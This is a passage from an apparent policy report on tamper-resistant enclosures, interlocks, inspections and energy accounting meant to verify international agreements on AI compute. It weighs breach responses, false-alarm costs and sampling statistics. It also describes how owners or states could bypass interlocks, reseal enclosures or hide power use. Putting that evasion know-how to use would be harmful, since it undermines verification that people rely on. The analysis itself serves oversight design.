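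A third method derives a secret key from the enclosure itself. Manufacturing gives each mesh slightly different capacitances, and *The Wiretap Channel for Capacitive PUF-Based Security Enclosures* (2022) describes how a device can turn these differences into a key. Engineers call a mesh used this way a physically unclonable function, or PUF. The device measures the mesh and recreates the key at each start instead of storing it. A breach changes the capacitances, so the device can no longer produce the key or decrypt anything that depends on it. This works even if the intruder opens the enclosure while the power is off.

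The measurement has to tolerate ageing and changes in temperature but still detect a small hole in the mesh. It is also slow. Petrie and Aarne note that deriving the key might take seconds, while some attacks call for a response within milliseconds. O'Gara and colleagues therefore suggest using the mesh to derive the key at start-up, and then as an active sensor that erases the key if someone breaks in while the device is running.

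### What FIPS 140 level 4 certifies

The best-known test of tamper-responsive hardware is FIPS 140, a four-level US government standard for devices that store and use cryptographic keys. According to a summary by the testing laboratory atsec (2019), a level 3 device must detect and respond to tampering with its covers and doors, while a level 4 device must have an envelope that detects tampering from any side. A level 4 device must also protect itself against abnormal temperatures and voltages, and against attempts to cause errors in its circuits.

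Staat and colleagues describe an Amazon key-management device, certified at level 3, that has a hard metal case with a removable cover and a tamper switch. They also describe IBM's 4767, a plug-in card certified at level 4, which has a security mesh and voltage and temperature sensors. IBM's older 4758 card was the first product to reach level 4. Tech Monitor reported IBM's claim that the card erased its secrets when it detected penetration, radiation, abnormal voltage, or excessive heat or cold.

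Few products have reached level 4. Petrie and Aarne counted four in April 2025, all from IBM and Private Machines. IBM (2023) describes its newer 4770 card as meeting level 4 of FIPS 140-2, the previous version of the standard. NIST, the US standards agency, scheduled all certificates under that version to move to a historical list after 21 September 2026, which affects purchasing but not the strength of the enclosures. Utimaco's *FIPS 140-3 Level 4 Is No Longer Just for Governments* advertises a product, sold as a card or a network appliance, whose level 4 validation under the new version was still in progress.

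A level 4 certificate doesn't show that an enclosure would stop a state attacker. NIST's *Security Requirements for Cryptographic Modules* (2019) covers sensitive but unclassified information, and gives hackers, political activists and economic competitors as examples of adversaries. It also states that conformance is "not sufficient to ensure that a particular module is secure".

Petrie and Aarne report that nobody has publicly broken the current level 4 devices. Researchers once extracted a key from the IBM 4758, but they exploited its software, not its enclosure. Manufacturers keep most details of their defences secret, which makes independent assessment difficult. Petrie and Aarne conclude that a state could probably defeat the best current enclosures, but that outsiders cannot easily estimate the cost per device.

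These devices also have an easier task than an accelerator's enclosure. A plug-in card gives off little heat, so its maker can wrap it completely, and it protects information, which it can erase instantly. An interlock has to stop the owner from using a chip, but erasing a key doesn't damage the chip's computing circuits.

### Why cutting the power is a weak response

A power interlock can switch off the accelerator when a sensor detects a breach, but an intruder who has opened the enclosure can restore power by connecting another supply to the conductors between the switch and the chip.

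A power cut still has some use as a first step, because it stops the current job and inspectors can restore power after a false alarm without having lost any hardware. To stop an intruder permanently, however, the response must destroy something the chip needs before the intruder can disable the response.

### Responses that outlast the breach

The mildest lasting response is to erase the attestation keys, which a device uses to sign reports about its own state. Without its keys, an accelerator can still compute, but it can no longer sign a false report that it is intact. Petrie and colleagues include this response in the flexHEG design. Petrie and Aarne add that each accelerator should frequently send a signed "all OK" message, so that inspectors can investigate any device that stops sending it.

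A designer can make the chip depend on information that the device can erase. For example, the enclosure's key might encrypt the firmware or the finely adjusted circuit settings that the accelerator needs to start. This is fragile against a state because, as Petrie and Aarne point out, a single employee of the manufacturer could leak the firmware and unlock every accelerator. Settings unique to each chip would be harder to replace, although an owner might work out how to recalibrate the chip. O'Gara and colleagues suggest putting some of the chip's functions in reconfigurable logic, whose design the device can delete when it detects a bypass. If every chip uses the same design, one leak could again unlock them all.

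One-time fuses and antifuses physically change the chip by permanently breaking or making a connection. If the chip works only while thousands or millions of these elements are in a particular state, changing many of them at once disables it for good. An owner couldn't reverse the change by finding a missing file. However, only the manufacturer can add these elements, so using them also means waiting for a new chip.

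Destructive overvoltage needs no change to the die. A store of energy inside the enclosure charges during normal operation and, after a breach, applies a voltage high enough to destroy the chip's circuits. Petrie and Aarne consider this a good option for retrofitting. They also mention, as a more experimental option, a thin layer of reactive material that would destroy parts of the chip with heat.

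| Response | Does the chip stop? | Does attestation stop? | Cost of a false alarm | Suits existing accelerators? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Power cut | Until the intruder connects another supply | Only while the power is off | A restart | Yes |
| Erased attestation keys | No | Yes | An inspection and new keys | Yes, with a separate security chip |
| Erased firmware key or settings | Until the owner obtains a copy or recalibrates the chip | Yes, if the keys go too | An inspection and a reload | Only if the manufacturer changes the firmware |
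| One-time fuses | Permanently, if they are spread through the die | Yes, if the chip signs the reports | A new accelerator | No |
| Destructive overvoltage | Permanently, if it damages enough circuits | Only if it also reaches the security chip | A new accelerator | Probably |

If an agreement only requires violations to be detected, erasing the attestation keys is enough. An interlock that has to stop an overt violator needs fuses or overvoltage. Only overvoltage is available for existing accelerators, and nobody appears to have published a test of it on a current data-centre accelerator.

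### Batteries and false alarms

Active sensors need electricity even when the accelerator is unplugged. Staat and colleagues require a battery and insist the system treat any loss of power as a breach, because an intruder could have altered the sensors while they were off. A sensor that draws 10 mW uses 88 Wh in a year, about the capacity of a large laptop battery. The battery also has to last through shipping and storage. O'Gara and colleagues propose a large battery outside the boundary and a small one inside. If someone removes the large battery, the small one triggers the response after a delay long enough for maintenance.

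An enclosure that uses a physical unclonable function (PUF) can do without a battery while the accelerator is off, but losing the key does not destroy any hardware. If the designer wants the enclosure to blow fuses or apply an overvoltage when someone tampers with it in storage, both the sensors and the response circuit need stored energy.

How serious a false alarm is depends on the response. The owner of an IBM card can restore lost keys from a backup, but an owner whose fuses blow loses an accelerator. Suppose that 100,000 accelerators, at $30,000 each, have their own enclosures. If each enclosure has a 0.1 per cent chance of a false alarm each year, the owner loses 100 accelerators a year, worth $3 million. At 1 per cent, the owner loses 1,000, worth $30 million. That is still fewer than the 4,000 ordinary failures a year estimated earlier, although O'Gara and colleagues warn that even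 a low rate per chip can disrupt training in a large cluster.

Proving such a low rate would take far more testing than anyone has published. If a system runs for time T without a false alarm, the true rate could be as high as about 3/T, at 95 per cent confidence. Ten days without a false alarm on one server could therefore mean a true rate of up to 110 a year. To show a rate below 0.1 per cent a year, a manufacturer would need to run 3,000 enclosures for a year without a false alarm.

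Simultaneous alarms are a greater danger than the average alarm rate. A cooling failure could overheat thousands of enclosures at once, and a long power cut could drain all their batteries. If the response were permanent, the owner could lose the whole $3 billion fleet in one accident. An enemy could also cause such an event deliberately. Petrie and Aarne warn that states might try to use flexHEG hardware to sabotage a rival's accelerators.

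A designer could reduce this risk by matching the response to the evidence. An abnormal temperature would trigger only a power cut, while destroying the chip would require both a broken mesh and a changed radio signal. But an intruder who can keep either of those two sensors from reporting tampering could then prevent the chip's destruction. Petrie and Aarne prefer a network in which any one sensor can trigger the response, which is safer against intruders but lets a single faulty sensor destroy an accelerator. Because destruction can't be undone, requiring signals from two sensors seems better until the manufacturer has a long record of false-alarm rates.

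### Tamper evidence and random inspections

Tamper-evident enclosures avoid most of these problems, because a false alarm leads only to an inspection. They can use seals, coatings that show damage, or a PUF key whose loss reveals a breach. Petrie and Aarne suggest using seals and round-the-clock cameras, as is done in monitoring nuclear materials, and note that data centres typically have such cameras already.

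Inspectors don't have to examine every enclosure. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) recommends routinely inspecting a random sample of the enclosures around monitoring devices, and the same method works for accelerators. If the owner has altered a share f of the fleet, an inspection notices an altered enclosure with probability p, and inspectors examine n enclosures, the chance of finding at least one is:

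1 − (1 − f × p)ⁿ

The table gives the result for 300 inspections.

| Share altered | Accelerators altered out of 100,000 | p = 1 | p = 0.5 | p = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 100 | 26% | 14% | 3% |
| 1% | 1,000 | 95% | 78% | 26% |
| 10% | 10,000 | Over 99.9% | Over 99.9% | 95% |

The size of the fleet hardly matters as long as it is much larger than the sample. Let p be the probability that inspecting a bypassed accelerator reveals the bypass. If 1 per cent of the fleet has been bypassed, inspectors need about 300 inspections for a 95 per cent chance of detecting at least one bypass when p is 1, about 600 when p is 0.5 and about 3,000 when p is 0.1. A seal that makes bypasses easier to detect can therefore save inspectors a lot of time.

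A violation of 1 per cent is worth catching because 1,000 accelerators, each running at the rate used earlier of 10¹⁵ operations per second, would reach the AI Act's threshold of 10²⁵ operations in 116 days. Annual inspections might come after the training had finished. With p at 0.5, carrying out 300 inspections every three months instead of once a year raises the chance of catching a lasting violation within a year from 78 to 99.8 per cent.

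These figures hold only if inspectors choose the enclosures themselves, at short notice, from a complete register. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) proposes using unique chip identifiers to confirm that the right chips are present and none are missing. Without this check, the owner could report the altered accelerators as lost or under repair.

The formula also assumes that the chance of noticing one altered enclosure is independent of the chance of noticing another, which is harder to ensure. An owner who has found a way to open and reclose a seal will use it on every enclosure they alter. Suppose there is an even chance that inspectors can always recognise the owner's method, and that otherwise they never can. The average p is still 0.5, but the chance of catching a 1 per cent violation in 300 inspections falls from 78 to 48 per cent, and further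 inspections can't raise it above 50. Using several kinds of seal helps more than inspecting more enclosures with the same kind.

### The record of seals

Petrie and Aarne, citing *Efficacy of Tamper-Indicating Devices* by Johnston, Garcia and Pacheco, say that some Cold War seals can apparently be broken. They still expect that an owner would struggle to break the seals on a large fraction of a data centre's accelerators unnoticed, and they recommend layering several kinds of protection.

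No published test seems to give a value of p for an enclosed accelerator, but a test team could measure it by opening and reclosing 60 enclosures, mixing them with several hundred untouched ones and asking inspectors to find them. If the inspectors found all 60, p would probably be at least 0.95 for that team's methods. The result wouldn't cover methods the team hadn't thought of, so the parties to an agreement should each supply a team and repeat the test as methods improve. Petrie and Aarne also want outside experts to attack any proposed enclosure before deployment.

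O'Gara and colleagues point out that there is a limit to how thorough inspections can be, even with cameras and seals. An inspector can compare a seal with a photograph in minutes, but opening the enclosure and examining the board takes much longer and requires resealing the enclosure afterwards. A sensible programme would check seals and signed messages on many accelerators and open the enclosures of only a few.

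### Energy accounting

An accelerator that runs without consent still draws electricity, so the parties can also look for energy that no module has reported. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* proposes comparing a data centre's actual power draw with the draw expected from its declared chips. With an interlock, each module can report what its accelerator actually used, and the comparison becomes:

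unexplained energy = site meter − sum of module reports − cooling and other loads

This could reveal accelerators whose power bypasses their modules. The site meter itself needs a tamper-evident enclosure and an independent calibration.

The method's precision limits how small a bypass it can detect. An error of 0.5 per cent on a 100 MW site is 500 kW, enough to hide about 250 accelerators at 2 kW each. If cooling and networking use 20 MW and the parties know this only to within 5 per cent, the uncertainty could hide another 1 MW, or 500 accelerators. Random errors in the modules largely cancel out across a large fleet, but a calibration error shared by every module does not.

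Ansari reports that training BLOOM, an earlier large language model, used about 3,600 kWh a day, an average of 150 kW. Three such runs would fit within the 500 kW error. Frontier training uses far more power and would be much easier to detect. Ansari also notes that power readings alone can't distinguish AI training from other heavy computing, and that no published study gives false-positive rates for detecting training this way. These limits matter less here because the interlock only needs to detect whether an accelerator is running without consent, whatever it is computing.

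Energy accounting becomes much more precise when consent has lapsed. If the accelerators are off and the rest of the site draws 5 MW, a 0.5 per cent error is only 25 kW, the load of about 12 accelerators. The parties could therefore withhold consent for an hour without warning and read the meter. This would interrupt legitimate work, but an hour every three months would take up less than 0.05 per cent of the year.

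An owner can also avoid the meter. A 500 kW diesel generator or a second grid connection could supply 250 accelerators without adding to the site's metered total, and the meter would not record power used by accelerators moved to another building. Inspectors therefore have to read the meter, trace every power supply to the site, and count the accelerators.

Inspections and energy accounting work better together. Suppose the meter limits a hidden violation to 250 of the site's 50,000 accelerators, or 0.5 per cent. With 300 inspections every three months and p at 0.5, inspectors would have a 53 per cent chance of finding it in the first round and a 95 per cent chance within a year, if the inspections are independent.

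### Whether evidence of tampering is enough

Ansari argues that hardware for AI agreements should aim for tamper-evident assurance, modeled on the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which verifies that states don't divert nuclear material to weapons. For companies and non-state groups, a bypass should be more expensive than compliance. A state could defeat the protection on individual chips, but it shouldn't be able to do so without leaving evidence. Physical attacks on chips don't scale well, so Ansari worries more about a backdoor inserted during design or manufacture.

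The flexHEG proposals agree with this for verification but not for commitments about the future. An owner who promises to keep to a limit next year could open the enclosures then and ignore the evidence of tampering. Petrie and Aarne argue that, to make such a promise binding, the hardware has to disable the accelerator permanently before an intruder can remove the control.

Ansari's point about scale is weak for an external power interlock, because a board-level bypass would cost only about 5 per cent of the accelerators' value in the earlier base case. Unless opening the enclosure takes a lot of time or destroys many chips, a state could bypass the interlocks on a whole fleet.

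The comparison with the IAEA also depends on how much time a warning leaves to respond. Suppose a violator secretly prepares replacement boards, then openly converts 800 accelerators a day, the pace of the 100 technicians in the earlier example. The other parties refuse all further permissions, so the sealed accelerators stop when their existing permissions expire. The converted accelerators would still pass 10²⁵ operations in total after 17 days. Diplomatic or economic pressure would have to work within that time, or the threat of it would have to deter the violator beforehand.

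The case for permanent disablement also has a weakness, because it depends on the response working nearly every time. In the same base case, a bypass paid for itself unless more than about 94 per cent of the chips were destroyed. If half the intrusions triggered the response, the owner would still recover 50,000 accelerators. The owner could also practise on 1,000 accelerators, 1 per cent of the fleet, and then use the best method on the rest. Using several different enclosure designs would force the owner to repeat that practice for each one.

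A disabling response also requires more of participating states than tamper evidence, which only requires them to admit inspectors. They would have to install hardware that could destroy their own accelerators after an accident or a rival's sabotage, and a state laboratory might still defeat the protection.

Petrie and Aarne have the better argument on the principle, because evidence alone can't stop an overt violator from computing. The two sides disagree less than they appear to about what to build first. Petrie and Aarne's own development plan starts with a tamper-evident enclosure that could be ready in one to three years. They treat a response strong enough for openly hostile states as a possible separate project, perhaps for governments with access to classified research on hardware security.
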